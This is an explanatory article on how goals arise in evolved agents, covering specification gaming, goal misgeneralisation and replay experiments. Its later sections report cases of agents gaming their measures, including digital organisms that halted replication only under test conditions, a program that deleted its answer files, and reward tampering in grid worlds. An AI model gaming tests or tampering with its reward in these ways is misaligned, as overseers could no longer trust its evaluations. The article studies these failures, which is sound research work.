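# Evolved embodied agents as a testbed for how goals arise and generalise

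## Evolved agents and the different things called a goal

Evolved embodied agents are simulated creatures or robots produced by an artificial version of natural selection. A computer program keeps a population of agents, copies those that do well by some standard with small random changes, discards the others, and repeats this over many generations. "Embodied" means that each agent has a body, real or simulated, and interacts with its surroundings only through that body. In *Evolutionary Machine Learning in Robotics*, Medvet, Nadizar and colleagues divide such an agent into a body, which senses and moves, and a controller, which chooses its actions and is usually a neural network.

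Engineers evolve agents to get better robots, and biologists do it to test ideas about evolution. The same experiments are also relevant to how goals arise. The experimenter knows the rule by which agents reproduce, because she wrote it. That rule is distinct from what the agents end up pursuing, but the two are easy to confuse because writers use "goal" for both, and for at least two other things.

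Most of the experiments come from two neighbouring fields, artificial life and evolutionary robotics. Researchers in artificial life evolve populations in computers to study evolution and lifelike behaviour in general. Those in evolutionary robotics use the same method to design controllers and bodies, and Karl Sims's virtual creatures of 1994 are among the field's founding works. Much of the vocabulary for goals that go wrong developed around reinforcement learning, which trains agents by reward within a single lifetime.

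### The evolutionary loop

*Evolutionary Robotics* (2015), a review of the field, describes a cycle of evaluation, selection and variation that usually begins with random genomes. A genome is the code that an agent inherits. To evaluate one, the program builds the controller or body it encodes, puts the agent in its environment, lets it act for a while and computes a fitness value from what happened. Agents with high fitness become parents. Their offspring carry mutated copies of their genomes, sometimes mixed with a second parent's, and the cycle repeats.

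Take an invented case: a motorised cart on a straight track. Six metres away, either to the left or to the right, stands a battery charger. A lamp hangs over the charger, and the charger hums. The cart's body (its morphology, in the field's language) has a motor, a light sensor and a microphone. Each sensor reads +1 if its source lies to the right, −1 if it lies to the left, and 0 when the cart has arrived at it. The controller is one line of arithmetic:

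velocity = *a* × light + *b* × hum

Velocity is in metres per second, with positive values to the right. The genome is the pair of numbers (*a*, *b*). All carts here have the same body, though a longer genome could also set wheel size or sensor placement.

The designer wants carts that get to the charger. Her program runs each cart for ten seconds with the charger on the left and ten seconds with it on the right. A cart's fitness is how many metres closer it gets to the charger, averaged over the two runs. The lamp and the hum are always in the same direction, so a cart approaches the charger at *a* + *b* metres per second and ends each run ten times that many metres closer, up to the full 6 metres. The two best carts of each generation each leave two offspring, an exact copy and a copy with a random change to one number.

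| Generation | Cart | *a* | *b* | *a* + *b* | Fitness (metres) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 2.0 | leaves offspring |
| 1 | B | −0.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −1.0 | dies out |
| 1 | C | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | leaves offspring |
| 1 | D | −0.3 | 0.0 | −0.3 | −3.0 | dies out |
| 2 | A, exact copy | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 2.0 | dies out |
| 2 | A, mutant | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 4.0 | leaves offspring |
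| 2 | C, exact copy | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | dies out |
| 2 | C, mutant | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 3.0 | leaves offspring |

Average fitness rises from −0.25 to 2.5 in one step. Suppose that in the third generation one mutation adds 0.2 to *a* in the A line and another adds 0.3 to *b* in the C line. This produces one cart with (0.7, −0.1) and another with (0.1, 0.5). Both have a sum of 0.6, so they reach the charger just as the ten seconds run out and score the maximum. The first, the light cart, steers almost entirely by the lamp, and the second, the hum cart, steers mostly by the hum. Fitness depends on *a* and *b* only through their sum, so further selection on this track cannot favour one cart over the other.

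### Selection with and without a score

In that example a program computes a number for each cart and ranks the carts by it. Evolution can also run without such a number. *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics* (Bredeche, Haasdijk and Prieto, 2017) reviews experiments in which robots pass their genomes to one another while they operate, and no central program picks the parents. Suppose twenty carts share one long track with a few chargers, and their batteries drain. A cart transmits its genome to any other cart that comes within a metre. When a cart's battery or its allotted time runs out, it picks one of the genomes it has received, mutates it and restarts with the new one.

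A genome now spreads if its carts stay charged and meet plenty of other carts. A cart that charges efficiently but meets no others leaves no copies of its genome. Selection therefore favours meeting others, although nobody wrote "meet others" into the program. Fitness is the number of copies left, which an observer can count only afterwards.

The two kinds of selection also mix. Bredeche and colleagues stress that when robots have a scored task and must also meet to reproduce, the selection pressure combines both, and the two may conflict. *Evolutionary Robotics* gives the example of a patrol, where robots cover the most ground by staying apart but need to meet to spread their genomes. The written score can therefore be an incomplete account of what selection favours. At the other extreme, *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Pratt, Mazloumi and Khoshnevis,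 2025) describes agents that came to forage by sight and prey on one another through reproduction, mutation and selection alone, with no reward or learning objective.

### Agents that also learn

The light cart and the hum cart keep their inherited values of *a* and *b* for life. Other agents learn during their lives, so evolution and learning both shape them, at different speeds. In most such work, offspring inherit only the starting point and the learning rule, not what the parent learned. Medvet and colleagues also mention Lamarckian set-ups, in which offspring inherit some of what a parent acquired.

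Learning need not involve reward. Under a Hebbian rule, for example, a connection changes strength according to the activity of the two neurons it joins, and nothing in the agent registers whether the outcome was good.

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, a number the agent receives after each step. The agent adjusts its policy (this field's word for the controller) by trial and error to increase the total reward over some period. An evolutionary algorithm uses a single value for a whole life and discards the record of what happened within it, while many reinforcement-learning methods use that record to estimate how good each action is in each situation. Evolution, however, can change the body as well as the controller. Singh, Lewis and Barto point out in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* that reinforcement-learning theory takes the reward as given and does not explain its source. In a robot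 laboratory, the reward comes from the experimenter. In an animal, it presumably comes from evolution, so Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, treat the reward function itself as something that evolutionary success can shape. An inner reward is a signal of this kind, which arises inside the agent and which the agent tries to increase through learning.

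### Four senses of "goal"

The "goal" of a cart could mean what the designer wanted, which is a cart parked at the charger with a full battery. It could also mean what selection favoured, which is metres of gap closed. If the cart learns from reward, the word could mean its inner reward. Or it could mean the cart's behavioural goal, the outcome that the cart keeps bringing about when circumstances change. On the original track all of these correspond to the same spot, so a single word seems enough.

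A small error in the program can separate what the designer wanted from what selection favours. Suppose the program adds up every metre a cart moves towards the charger but doesn't subtract the metres it moves away, and the sensors refresh only once a second. A cart with a sum of 0.6 rolls up to the charger, stops and scores 6. A cart with a sum of 4 covers four metres in the first second, overshoots in the next, and then shuttles between two metres short of the charger and two metres past it. It scores 4 in the first second and 2 in each of the other nine, for a total of 22, without ever stopping to charge.

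Suppose the score is correct again and the cart can now learn. Its genome specifies brightness as an inner reward, and during its life the cart tries small changes to *a* and *b* and keeps those that bring it to brighter places sooner. Fitness still depends on distance to the charger, but the genome does perfectly well on this track because the charger is always the brightest place. Brightness may even work better as a reward than battery charge would, because it changes with every metre, while charge arrives only at the end.

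An agent's inner reward and its behavioural goal can also differ. A cart that learns from brightness might settle on (0.1, 0.5), the same numbers as the hum cart, because following the hum has always led to the light. If we then move the lamp away from the charger and switch learning off, the cart will drive towards the hum and away from the light, the only thing its inner reward ever registered. With learning left on, it would probably turn round eventually.

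The two fixed carts show most plainly how a behavioural goal can differ from what selection favoured. They had identical fitness in every trial of their evolution, but they behave differently when the lamp is six metres to the right and the humming charger is six metres to the left. The light cart's velocity is 0.7 × 1 + (−0.1) × (−1) = 0.8, so it reaches the lamp in seven and a half seconds and stays there, twelve metres from the charger, with a score of −6. The hum cart's velocity is 0.1 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.4, so it moves left and scores 4. This is a cue-conflict test, which separates two features that had always occurred together. The lamp is a proxy, meaning a feature that was correlated with fitness during evolution but need not be later.

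In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) use "optimizer" only for a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a person searched for a shape that would, but the cap itself does no searching. The light cart, which runs on a line of arithmetic, doesn't search either, so they would say that it has a purpose but does not pursue a goal. They call the objective used in such an internal search a mesa-objective. It differs from an inner reward, which drives learning. An agent can have either without the other, and the light cart has neither.

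They also warn that a behavioural objective is too easy to attribute, since any object can count as pursuing the objective of behaving exactly as it does. Requiring constancy across changed circumstances solves much of this problem. The light cart ends up at the lamp from the left, from the right and after a shove, and someone who knows that can predict what it will do in places it has never been. But such a prediction doesn't establish what happens inside the cart. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) uses "internally-represented goals" for the stronger case, where a policy consistently chooses its behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to favoured outcomes. A record of where an evolved agent goes is not enough to show that it does this.

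### Specification gaming, goal misgeneralisation and capability failure

The shuttling cart is a case of specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines this as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Its example is a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and received reward for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. In such cases, what the designer wanted differs from what selection (or reward) favoured, and the agent can do exactly what was favoured.

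Every score that the light cart's designer gave during evolution was right, but the scores left open which of two rules a cart should follow. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) starts from a situation in which two settings of a system's parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, both do well on the training data but behave differently in the test. For the carts, θ is the pair (*a*, *b*). The paper defines goal misgeneralisation as occurring when, in the test setting, the system has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour is not consistent with that goal and is consistent with some other goal. "Consistent with a goal" means only that one can view the behaviour as performing that task well; the definition does not require an inner representation or a desire. In goal misgeneralisation, the behavioural goal differs from what selection favoured.

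A capability failure is a different kind of breakdown. If dust covers both sensors, both read 0, and the cart stays where it started and scores 0. It then has no behavioural goal to compare with anything. The light cart, which was working properly, scored −6. Shah and colleagues see the same asymmetry in their experiments, where an agent that competently followed a misleading guide did far worse than one that did nothing. The two kinds of failure also need different remedies. A stronger motor helps a cart that is too slow, but it also takes the light cart to the wrong end of the track sooner. Ngo and colleagues make the same point about agents that plan, where better prediction reduces incompetence but can make a misdirected agent worse.

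On a strict reading, the light cart does not meet the condition about capabilities, so it is not a case of goal misgeneralisation, even though it looks like one. Shah and colleagues provisionally count a system as capable of a task if it needs only a little tuning to do the task well, compared with learning from scratch. For a full score in the separated world, *b* must exceed *a* by 0.6. A blank cart with (0, 0) is 0.6 short of that and the light cart is 1.4 short, so the light cart has further to go than a cart that starts from scratch. A legged creature that took hundreds of generations to learn to walk, and that needs only a small change in steering to walk somewhere else, would easily meet the condition.

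The line between specification gaming and misgeneralisation also depends on how much counts as part of the specification. Krakovna and colleagues use the term broadly and include the choice of training environment. By that standard, the designer who always hung the lamp over the charger misspecified the task and is partly responsible for the light cart's error. Shah and colleagues consider only whether the feedback was correct, which it was. The narrower usage is more helpful for evolved agents, because an experimenter can check every score that a program gave, whereas almost any failure in a new place can be blamed on too little variety in the training environment.

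Specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation are both hard to apply to populations that evolve without a score. Nobody intended the twenty carts on the shared track to do anything in particular, so they have no intended goal to game. We can still ask whether their descendants, in a changed world, keep doing what used to leave copies but no longer does. We can answer that question if we treat reproduction under the old conditions as the intended goal, though Shah and colleagues did not make that substitution.

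## What simulated evolution lets a researcher test

Human beings and reinforcement-learning agents are the two obvious cases for studying how selection or training produces goals. Human evolution produced creatures with many goals, but it happened once, under pressures nobody recorded, and nobody can rerun it. How much it can teach us about AI is disputed. The record is thin even for traits much simpler than human desires. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Associative Learning*, Pontes, Mobley and colleagues (2020) point out that associative learning, the ability to link a cue to a response through experience, left no fossils from when it first evolved. Comparing living species also reveals little about the selection pressures behind it.

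Reinforcement learning gives an experimenter far more control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a demonstration of goal misgeneralisation in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that the agent received the reward if and only if it collected the coin, so the reward was not at fault. But the researchers wrote that reward, so the experiment can't show how an agent comes to have a reward of its own.

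Simulated evolution keeps most of this control without specifying the inner reward. *Machine Learned Learning Machines* (2017) describes agents controlled by Markov Brains, which are evolvable networks of logic gates. The researchers added gates that change during an agent's life in response to feedback, but supplied no outside signal of how well the agent was doing. The evolved networks produced the feedback themselves, from the results of their actions.

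### Six kinds of control

| What the experimenter can do | Question she can then answer | Possible with human evolution? | Possible with reinforcement learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the fitness rule in the code | Does the agent pursue what selection favoured? | No | Yes, for the reward |
| Rerun history from new random seeds | Does this pressure usually produce this goal, or was it luck? | No | Yes |
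| Revive any ancestor | When did the outcome become likely? | No | Yes, from saved copies |
| Change the environment, the senses or the body alone | Which condition made the difference? | No | Yes, though the body is usually fixed |
| Take a small controller apart | What produces the behaviour? | No | Yes, if the network is small |
| Stop selection at a chosen moment | Is new behaviour left over from old selection, or a fresh adaptation? | No | Yes, by stopping training |

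Reinforcement learning gives the experimenter most of the same control. The advantage of evolved agents is that the experimenter controls a process that can also produce rewards, learning rules and bodies.

Pontes and colleagues worked in Avida, a platform on which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for space. Their organisms had to follow a trail of nutrients across a grid. The score was the number of new nutrient squares an organism visited, minus its visits to empty squares, divided by the number of nutrients in the trail. A higher score made an organism's offspring run faster and so reproduce sooner. An organism could sense the square it stood on but not its score, so any internal way of judging a step good or bad had to evolve. The researchers report that an innate way of doing this evolved alongside the behaviour. Fitness depended on more than the score, because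 limited space and a maximum age also favoured fast reproduction, and some organisms reproduced before they reached the end of the trail.

Rerunning evolution shows how much of an outcome is luck. Ferguson and Ofria (2023), in *Potentiating Mutations Facilitate the Evolution of Associative Learning in Digital Organisms*, started 200 populations from the same ancestor in a simplified version of this task. Each organism received random codes for "left" and "right" at birth, so the best strategy was to learn them. After about 3,600 generations, the most common organism learned the codes in only 16 populations. In 140 others, it took wrong turns and corrected them without learning from the mistake. Someone who saw only one run would most likely conclude that this selection pressure produces error correction, but about one time in twelve would conclude that it produces learning. We have only one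 run of human evolution, but a thousand reruns with the lamp-and-hum carts would show how often that track produces a light cart.

A computer can also save every ancestor. Ferguson and Ofria took four lineages that had ended in learning and restarted evolution 50 times from every fiftieth ancestor, up to the thousandth. The share of restarts that evolved learning estimates how likely learning had become by that point. Where the share rose most, they repeated the procedure for every ancestor. In one lineage, a single mutation raised the share by 64 percentage points, 26 steps before learning appeared. That mutation was harmful when it happened because it wiped out the organisms' existing partial learning. Estimates from 50 restarts are rough (a true 50 per cent could easily come out as 40 or 60), but a jump of 64 points is too large to be noise.

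In *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments*, Ferguson and Lalejini (2026) found a similar gap between current scores and the chance of later success in simpler programs, which had to classify numbers as small, large or neither. Only three of 1,000 populations solved the task. They restarted each of these three 100 times from every generation up to its solution. In one population, the chance of success jumped from 1 to 40 per cent in a single generation, while the best score stayed at 75 per cent. Neither experiment examined goals, but if goals behave the same way, an agent's eventual goal could become likely well before its performance changes.

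Ferguson and Lalejini also describe "engineered replays", which restart a population after a deliberate change. For example, if an offspring differs from its parent by two mutations, the experimenter can build one version with only the first and another with only the second, and run both. She could also restart the carts from their second generation with the lamp hung away from the charger in some trials.

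Pontes and colleagues changed only the layout of the trails. In three environments the trails began predictably, for example with a first turn that always went right. In the fourth, the first two turns were random. Organisms finished the trail in 18, 13 and 23 of 50 runs in the predictable environments, but in none of 50 in the random one, where no organism got past the first turn. All four environments offered cues worth learning, so the difference in results came from the opening turns. Without an easy start, the organisms never evolved the simple reflexes on which learning could build. Bejjani and colleagues, in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, similarly varied their agents' senses and abilities, switching compass, vision and the capacity to attack on or off.

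Researchers can read small controllers line by line. This let Ferguson and Ofria explain why their harmful mutation mattered. The older program told left from right by checking which code was smaller, which works only half the time. The mutation replaced that check with a test for equality, which works whatever the codes are. The method has limits even for programs this short. In another lineage, 34 changes to the program came between the key mutation and the first appearance of learning, and Ferguson and Ofria did not try to separate their effects.

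The last kind of control is to switch off mutation and selection before changing the environment. Whatever the agents do in the new environment is then left over from the old one. If evolution continued, new behaviour could be a new adaptation instead. It is hard to rule this out in people, because selection continued as their surroundings changed.

Pontes and colleagues ran a test of this kind by putting organisms from finished runs on unfamiliar trails. Most of those that had evolved to memorise a turn cue depended on the opening pattern they had evolved with and did not get far without it, which looks like a capability failure. In two runs the learning did carry over to new trails, and the researchers tested those organisms further by swapping the turn cues partway along. The organisms took wrong turns and stepped off the trail, but found their way back and continued to the end. This suggests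 that their behavioural goal was closer to "stay on the trail" than to "obey the cue", although the experiment was not designed to identify that goal.

### What a body adds, and what it costs

*Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld*, by Yaeger, describes an artificial ecology called PolyWorld in which agents use energy for every action and for the activity of their neurons. They regain energy by eating, and they can kill and eat one another. An agent's inherited size affects how fast it burns energy, how much it can store and how it fares in a fight. Until a population can sustain itself, PolyWorld may use a temporary score that rewards eating, mating, long life, energy left at death and moving. After that, survival is the only fitness function. An agent in such a world has to trade off several needs, while a program that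 classifies numbers only has to get its output right, so there is more room for the agent's priorities to differ from what a designer would expect.

An embodied agent can also succeed in ways that nobody listed in advance. When Karl Sims first selected virtual creatures for forward motion, he got tall, rigid bodies that moved forward by falling over, as Lehman (2019) recounts in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*.

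The same richness makes results harder to interpret. If one creature reaches the food and another ends up elsewhere, the second may have a different goal, or it may just move badly. A body part can also look useful when it isn't. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a swimming creature with a small, neatly placed fin on its back that did nothing for its swimming. Mutations in that program could shrink a body part but never delete it, and the fin was the remnant of a large block on one of the creature's early ancestors.

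Simulating bodies and ecologies also makes experiments slower. Yaeger's larger simulations, with over 300 agents, took about a week to run 500 generations on a Silicon Graphics workstation. On a modern H100 processor, Bejjani and colleagues needed about ten hours for one run of their largest world. Ferguson and Lalejini's replays required more than 36,000 runs, which would take decades on one H100 in that world. In practice, agents have had less of a body in studies with more thorough replays. The organisms of Pontes and colleagues moved around a two-dimensional arena, those of Ferguson and Ofria only switched between four states, and Ferguson and Lalejini's programs had no surroundings at all.

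### Lehman's safety problems

In his paper, Lehman asked researchers who use evolution as a design method to work on AI safety. He took five problems from a 2016 list by Dario Amodei and colleagues and applied them to an imaginary office-cleaning robot with an evolved controller.

Three of them concern the gap between what the designer wanted and what selection favours. The robot may clean well but knock over a vase on the way, a negative side effect, because its fitness function has no penalty for breakages. It may make new messes because it scores a point for each one it cleans up. Lehman calls this reward hacking, and it is a form of specification gaming. Or it may hide dirt under the rug, because careful inspection takes a lot of effort and the designer scores it on a quick glance. The general problem of combining quick measures with accurate ones that take more effort is called scalable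 oversight.

Safe exploration is a problem even with a perfect fitness function, because a robot may break several vases while it learns not to. Robustness to distributional shift covers every situation that did not arise in training, so it includes both goal misgeneralisation and capability failure, which Lehman does not separate.

Lehman thought the field's usual experiments were poorly suited to studying such problems. A typical simulated robot drives around an enclosure that holds only walls and the objects of its task, so it has nothing to break. Experimenters also often test it in the same situations in which it evolved. Lehman suggested adding deep holes and fragile valuables to mazes, reserving some environments for testing, and generating environments whose features drift as evolution proceeds. He proposed comparing methods on the drifting environments by counting catastrophic failures.

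That count is too coarse for questions about goals because it combines robots that fall into a hole because they are lost with robots that drive into one while pursuing the wrong goal. To distinguish these failures, researchers would have to include cue-conflict tests, like the one with the lamp and the hum, in the reserved environments.

Lehman also suggested that researchers could use evolution, which is good at producing variety, to generate unusual test situations that expose hidden flaws in other AI systems. He left open whether evolved systems, particularly those that evolve without an explicit objective, raise safety problems of their own.

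### Worlds that contain only what their authors put in

One objection is that a small simulated world contains only what its designers put there, so whatever evolves in it just reflects their assumptions. PolyWorld lends this some support. Yaeger wanted complex survival strategies to emerge without anyone programming them, but he built in eating, mating and fighting, each with its own neuron. The agents therefore didn't have to evolve the ability to attack, only the tendency to use it when it was advantageous.

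Simulated evolution can produce results that the researchers who built it did not expect. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for cases in which digital evolution had surprised them, and published 32 of the 90 submissions. In one case, Tom Ray built Tierra, a world of self-copying programs, in 1990. He expected to spend perhaps years tinkering before anything interesting happened, but a complex ecology appeared the first time the system ran without crashing. The organisms that evolved in Tierra included parasites that used their neighbours' code to copy themselves, and hosts that were immune to them. For many programs, the only way to find out what the rules will produce is to run them. The collection can't show how common surprises are, because its organisers asked for surprises and picked the best, and each case relies on the researcher's own account of what they expected. But a few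 well-documented cases are enough to refute the objection if it means that researchers always know the results in advance.

Pontes and colleagues argue that evolution in Avida is real, even though the trails and nutrients are simulated, because the programs actually copy themselves, vary and compete for space.

A weaker version of the objection still holds. The author of a world decides what exists in it and what an agent can sense, and this limits the goals that can evolve there. The cart has a light sensor and a microphone, so it can follow the lamp, the hum or some mixture of the two, but no number of reruns will produce a cart that seeks out the warmth of the charger. Selection and chance determine which cues it follows, and the author may well not know the result in advance. An evolved agent that follows an unintended proxy is therefore informative even in a very small world. One that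 does what its designer wanted is less informative, because there may have been no other proxy for it to follow.

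## When the fitness measure rewards something unintended

The best-known case of specification gaming by evolved agents comes from Karl Sims's first attempt to evolve walking creatures, which produced bodies that fell over instead.

### Sims's falling towers

Sims built his creatures from rigid blocks connected by joints. A small neural network read sensors in the limbs and set the torque at each joint. The genome encoded both the blocks and the network, so body and controller evolved together. Sims hoped the creatures would evolve limbs or snake-like motions to push themselves along the ground. As Lehman and colleagues recount, his fitness measure was a creature's average ground velocity over a life of ten simulated seconds. The creatures that evolved were tall and rigid and got their speed by falling over, with some continuing into a somersault.

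The average ground speed a creature can gain by falling over is roughly proportional to its height. Suppose the creature is a thin, uniform pole, *h* metres tall, that tips over while its foot stays in place. Its centre of mass moves *h*/2 metres sideways, so its average ground speed over ten seconds is *h*/20 metres per second, which is 0.1 for a 2-metre pole and 0.4 for an 8-metre one.

The pole moves much faster than this during the fall itself. By the time it has tilted through an angle θ, gravity has done work equal to *mg*(*h*/2)(1 − cos θ), where *m* is the pole's mass and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. All of this becomes energy of rotation, (1/6)*mh*²ω², where ω is the rate of turning. Therefore

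ω² = (3*g*/*h*)(1 − cos θ)

The centre of mass moves forward at (*h*/2) ω cos θ. This is greatest when cos θ = 2/3, a tilt of about 48 degrees, and the peak forward speed is

*v* = √(*gh*) / 3

That is about 1.5 metres per second for the 2-metre pole and 3 for the 8-metre one. A pole that lands and lies still loses all of this speed. A 2-metre pole that kept moving at its peak speed would score close to 1.5 instead of 0.1, which is presumably why somersaults scored higher.

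Both the average and the peak rise with height, so a mutation that makes a tower taller improves its score at once, even if the tower has no working muscles. Walking requires joints that push in the right order, and a creature that has only partly evolved such a gait may hardly move. Early in a run, growing taller is probably the easier way to raise the score.

A longer trial would not remove the exploit. Extending the trial to 100 seconds would divide the pole's score by ten, but a pole ten times as tall would restore it. Sims instead ran each creature without friction or muscle forces until its centre of mass stopped sinking, and only then started to score its movement. A pole already lying flat cannot gain speed by falling, so it scores zero unless it can push itself along. A tower with a broad enough foot could still stand through the settling period and tip itself over afterwards, but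 in practice the later runs produced creatures that crawled, hopped and walked.

### Exploits of the measure, the simulator and the test

Changing a fitness measure to close one loophole can open another. Peter Krcah, who built on Sims's work, wanted creatures that jump, and at first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Lehman and colleagues report that most runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm off the ground, but some produced tall towers that scored well without moving. Krcah then scored creatures by the greatest height reached by the block that had started lowest. Some of the new creatures improved on the earlier jumps nearly tenfold. They had a heavy "head" on top of a long thin pole, and they kicked their foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot, the block that had started lowest, high into the air. Scoring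 whichever part is lowest at each moment would remove this exploit, because the head is near the ground when the foot is high.

Krcah's physics worked correctly and his fitness measure was at fault, but in other cases the measure was reasonable and evolution exploited a flaw in the simulator. Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots, made of many small cells, to move across the ground. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells. During a long step, a robot's bottom cells could sink into the ground before the program registered the collision and pushed them out with a corrective force. This gave the robot extra energy, which it used to vibrate quickly across the floor.

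The energy supplied depends strongly on the length of the time step. A cell moving down at 1 metre per second can sink 1 mm in a step of 0.001 seconds, but 10 mm in a step of 0.01 seconds. If the corrective force grows in proportion to depth, as a spring's does, the longer step supplies a hundred times as much energy. Cheney's team increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum size of a robot and changed how the program calculated the time step.

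Sims's first simulator moved each body part in a straight line during a time step, and the errors added up when parts moved fast. Some swimmers evolved to twitch small parts rapidly, which sent them through the water at impossible speeds. In *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, Sims mentions a reel of "bloopers" with other unexpected methods of cheating.

A third kind of exploit depends on the difference between a test and the conditions outside it. Charles Ofria was studying self-copying digital organisms under high mutation rates, and wanted to stop them from evolving faster replication. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test always supplied the same inputs, and that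 the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then replicated quickly outside it.

Ofria first tried to fix the problem by drawing the test inputs from the same random distribution as the normal environment. The organisms then evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their replication only some of the time. An organism that did so half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test, and its surviving copies then replicated faster. Ofria finally dropped the separate test and instead tracked replication rates along each lineage, removing any organism, while it was running, that would have out-replicated its ancestors. These behaviours could evolve without any organism representing the test or knowing about Ofria, because organisms that happened to halt in response to certain inputs survived and passed the response on to their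 descendants.

### Why the catalogue gives no rate

Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising results and picked the best, so their collection cannot show how common exploits are. Only some of the cases are exploits. Others are legitimate solutions that were better than the researchers expected, or results that resemble something in biology.

The catalogue describes a gap between intended and actual selection as "likely the most common way digital evolution surprises its practitioners". That may well be right, but it is based on the authors' experience. Calculating how often exploits occur would require knowing how many experiments could have produced one. The same stories could have come from a field where exploits spoil half of all experiments or from a much larger one where they spoil one in a hundred. Individual stories often lack counts too. Krcah's static towers, for example,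 are described as appearing "occasionally".

Published papers are no better for estimating how often fitness measures reward something unintended. Lehman and colleagues point out that papers usually report the final, successful version of an experiment and leave out the faulty fitness functions that came before it. An exploit that raises scores only slightly may also escape notice, because people tend to inspect results that look too good.

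### Nilsen's experiments on reward tampering

In one of the catalogue's cases, evolving computer programs were scored on how closely their output matched the correct answers, which were stored in text files. One program deleted the files, and it and all its peers then received perfect scores.

Reward tampering means raising a score by changing the process that computes it or by feeding that process false information. In the University of Oslo master's thesis *Reward Tampering and Evolutionary Computation*, Nilsen (2021) studied it in evolved neural networks that moved an agent around two small grids for 100 steps. Besides the fitness score, each grid computed a safety score, which counted only what the designer wanted and was not used for selection.

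In the first grid, Rocks and Diamonds, an agent gained a point for each step the diamond was in the goal area and lost a point for each step a rock was there. The intended behaviour was to push the diamond in and leave the three rocks alone, which could earn at most 93 points. But the grid had a square that reversed the sign of the rock score. An agent that stepped on it and then pushed everything into the goal area gained 4 points per step, while its safety score fell by 2 per step. The maximum fitness was 300, and any score above 93 required this tampering.

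The second grid was a garden in which an agent scored points for every tomato plant that appeared watered. Plants dried out at random, so the intended behaviour was to keep moving and water the dry ones. One square made all the plants look watered to the agent, whether or not they were. An agent that went straight there and stayed could score about 54, while watering the plants as intended scored about 15.

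Tampering is harder in the rocks grid than in the garden grid. With the rocks, it takes more work than the intended task, because the agent has to visit a switch and then push four objects instead of one. In the garden, the agent only has to walk to a square.

Nilsen compared four evolutionary algorithms, running each set-up ten times with a million evaluations per run. NEAT selects for fitness and maintains variety among genomes. Novelty Search ignores fitness and selects agents that behave differently from the others. Novelty Search with Local Competition also selects for differences in behaviour, but keeps agents that score better than others with similar behaviour. MAP-Elites divides the possible behaviours into cells and keeps the highest-scoring agent in each.

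NEAT did badly on both grids. On the rock grid, it found high-scoring agents that tampered, and the safety score of even its safest agents eventually fell to 0. On the garden grid, it found no agents that did the task well, and its average fitness rose above the highest score possible from actually tending the garden.

The other three algorithms need a description of behaviour in order to tell whether two agents differ. Nilsen tried a description tailored to each grid, such as the final positions of the diamond and rocks, and a general one based only on the agent's moves. For each run, he recorded the safety score of the safest agent in the final population. The medians were:

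| Grid | Algorithm | Tailored description | General description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocks and Diamonds | Novelty Search | 93 | 0 |
| Rocks and Diamonds | Novelty Search with Local Competition | 93 | 93 |
| Rocks and Diamonds | MAP-Elites | 93 | 93 |
| Tomato garden | Novelty Search | 11.2 | 8.9 |
| Tomato garden | Novelty Search with Local Competition | 13.2 | 8.3 |
| Tomato garden | MAP-Elites | 13.5 | 11.7 |

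Even the low safety scores for the garden overstate how well the agents behaved. Plants that start out watered take time to dry, so an agent earns some safety score without doing any gardening. With the general description, every agent in all ten final populations of Novelty Search with Local Competition tampered, yet the median safety score was still 8.3.

Nilsen concludes that searching for varied behaviour helps against reward tampering, but the results support only the narrower claim that variety can preserve some safe agents alongside the tamperers. In Rocks and Diamonds, the two algorithms that combine variety with fitness kept a perfectly safe agent in all ten runs when they used the tailored description. But over the same runs, average fitness rose and average safety fell. The highest-scoring agent in the final population was still a tamperer. To find the safe one, someone would have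 needed to see the hidden safety score or inspect each agent's behaviour.

The tailored descriptions also included some information that the fitness score lacked. Among agents that end with the diamond in the goal area and the rocks outside, reversing the rock score gains little, because there are no rocks in the goal area to count. The highest-scoring agent in that group, which MAP-Elites keeps, is therefore likely to be safe. In the garden, the description included the number of plants an agent had actually watered, which Nilsen admits may be unrealistically specific to the task. A designer who can measure that could put it in the fitness function instead.

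Without such help, safe agents survived well only where tampering was the harder option. Nilsen regards the grids as minimal checks, and passing them does not guarantee safety in a more realistic task.

### Faulty specifications and goals that generalise wrongly

Sims's towers, Krcah's somersaulting poles and Nilsen's tamperers all did what selection favoured. Lehman treats the wrong objective function as a separate category of safety problem, and these cases belong in that category. They show that a designer can easily fail to specify what she wants, but they give little evidence of what an agent will pursue when conditions change.

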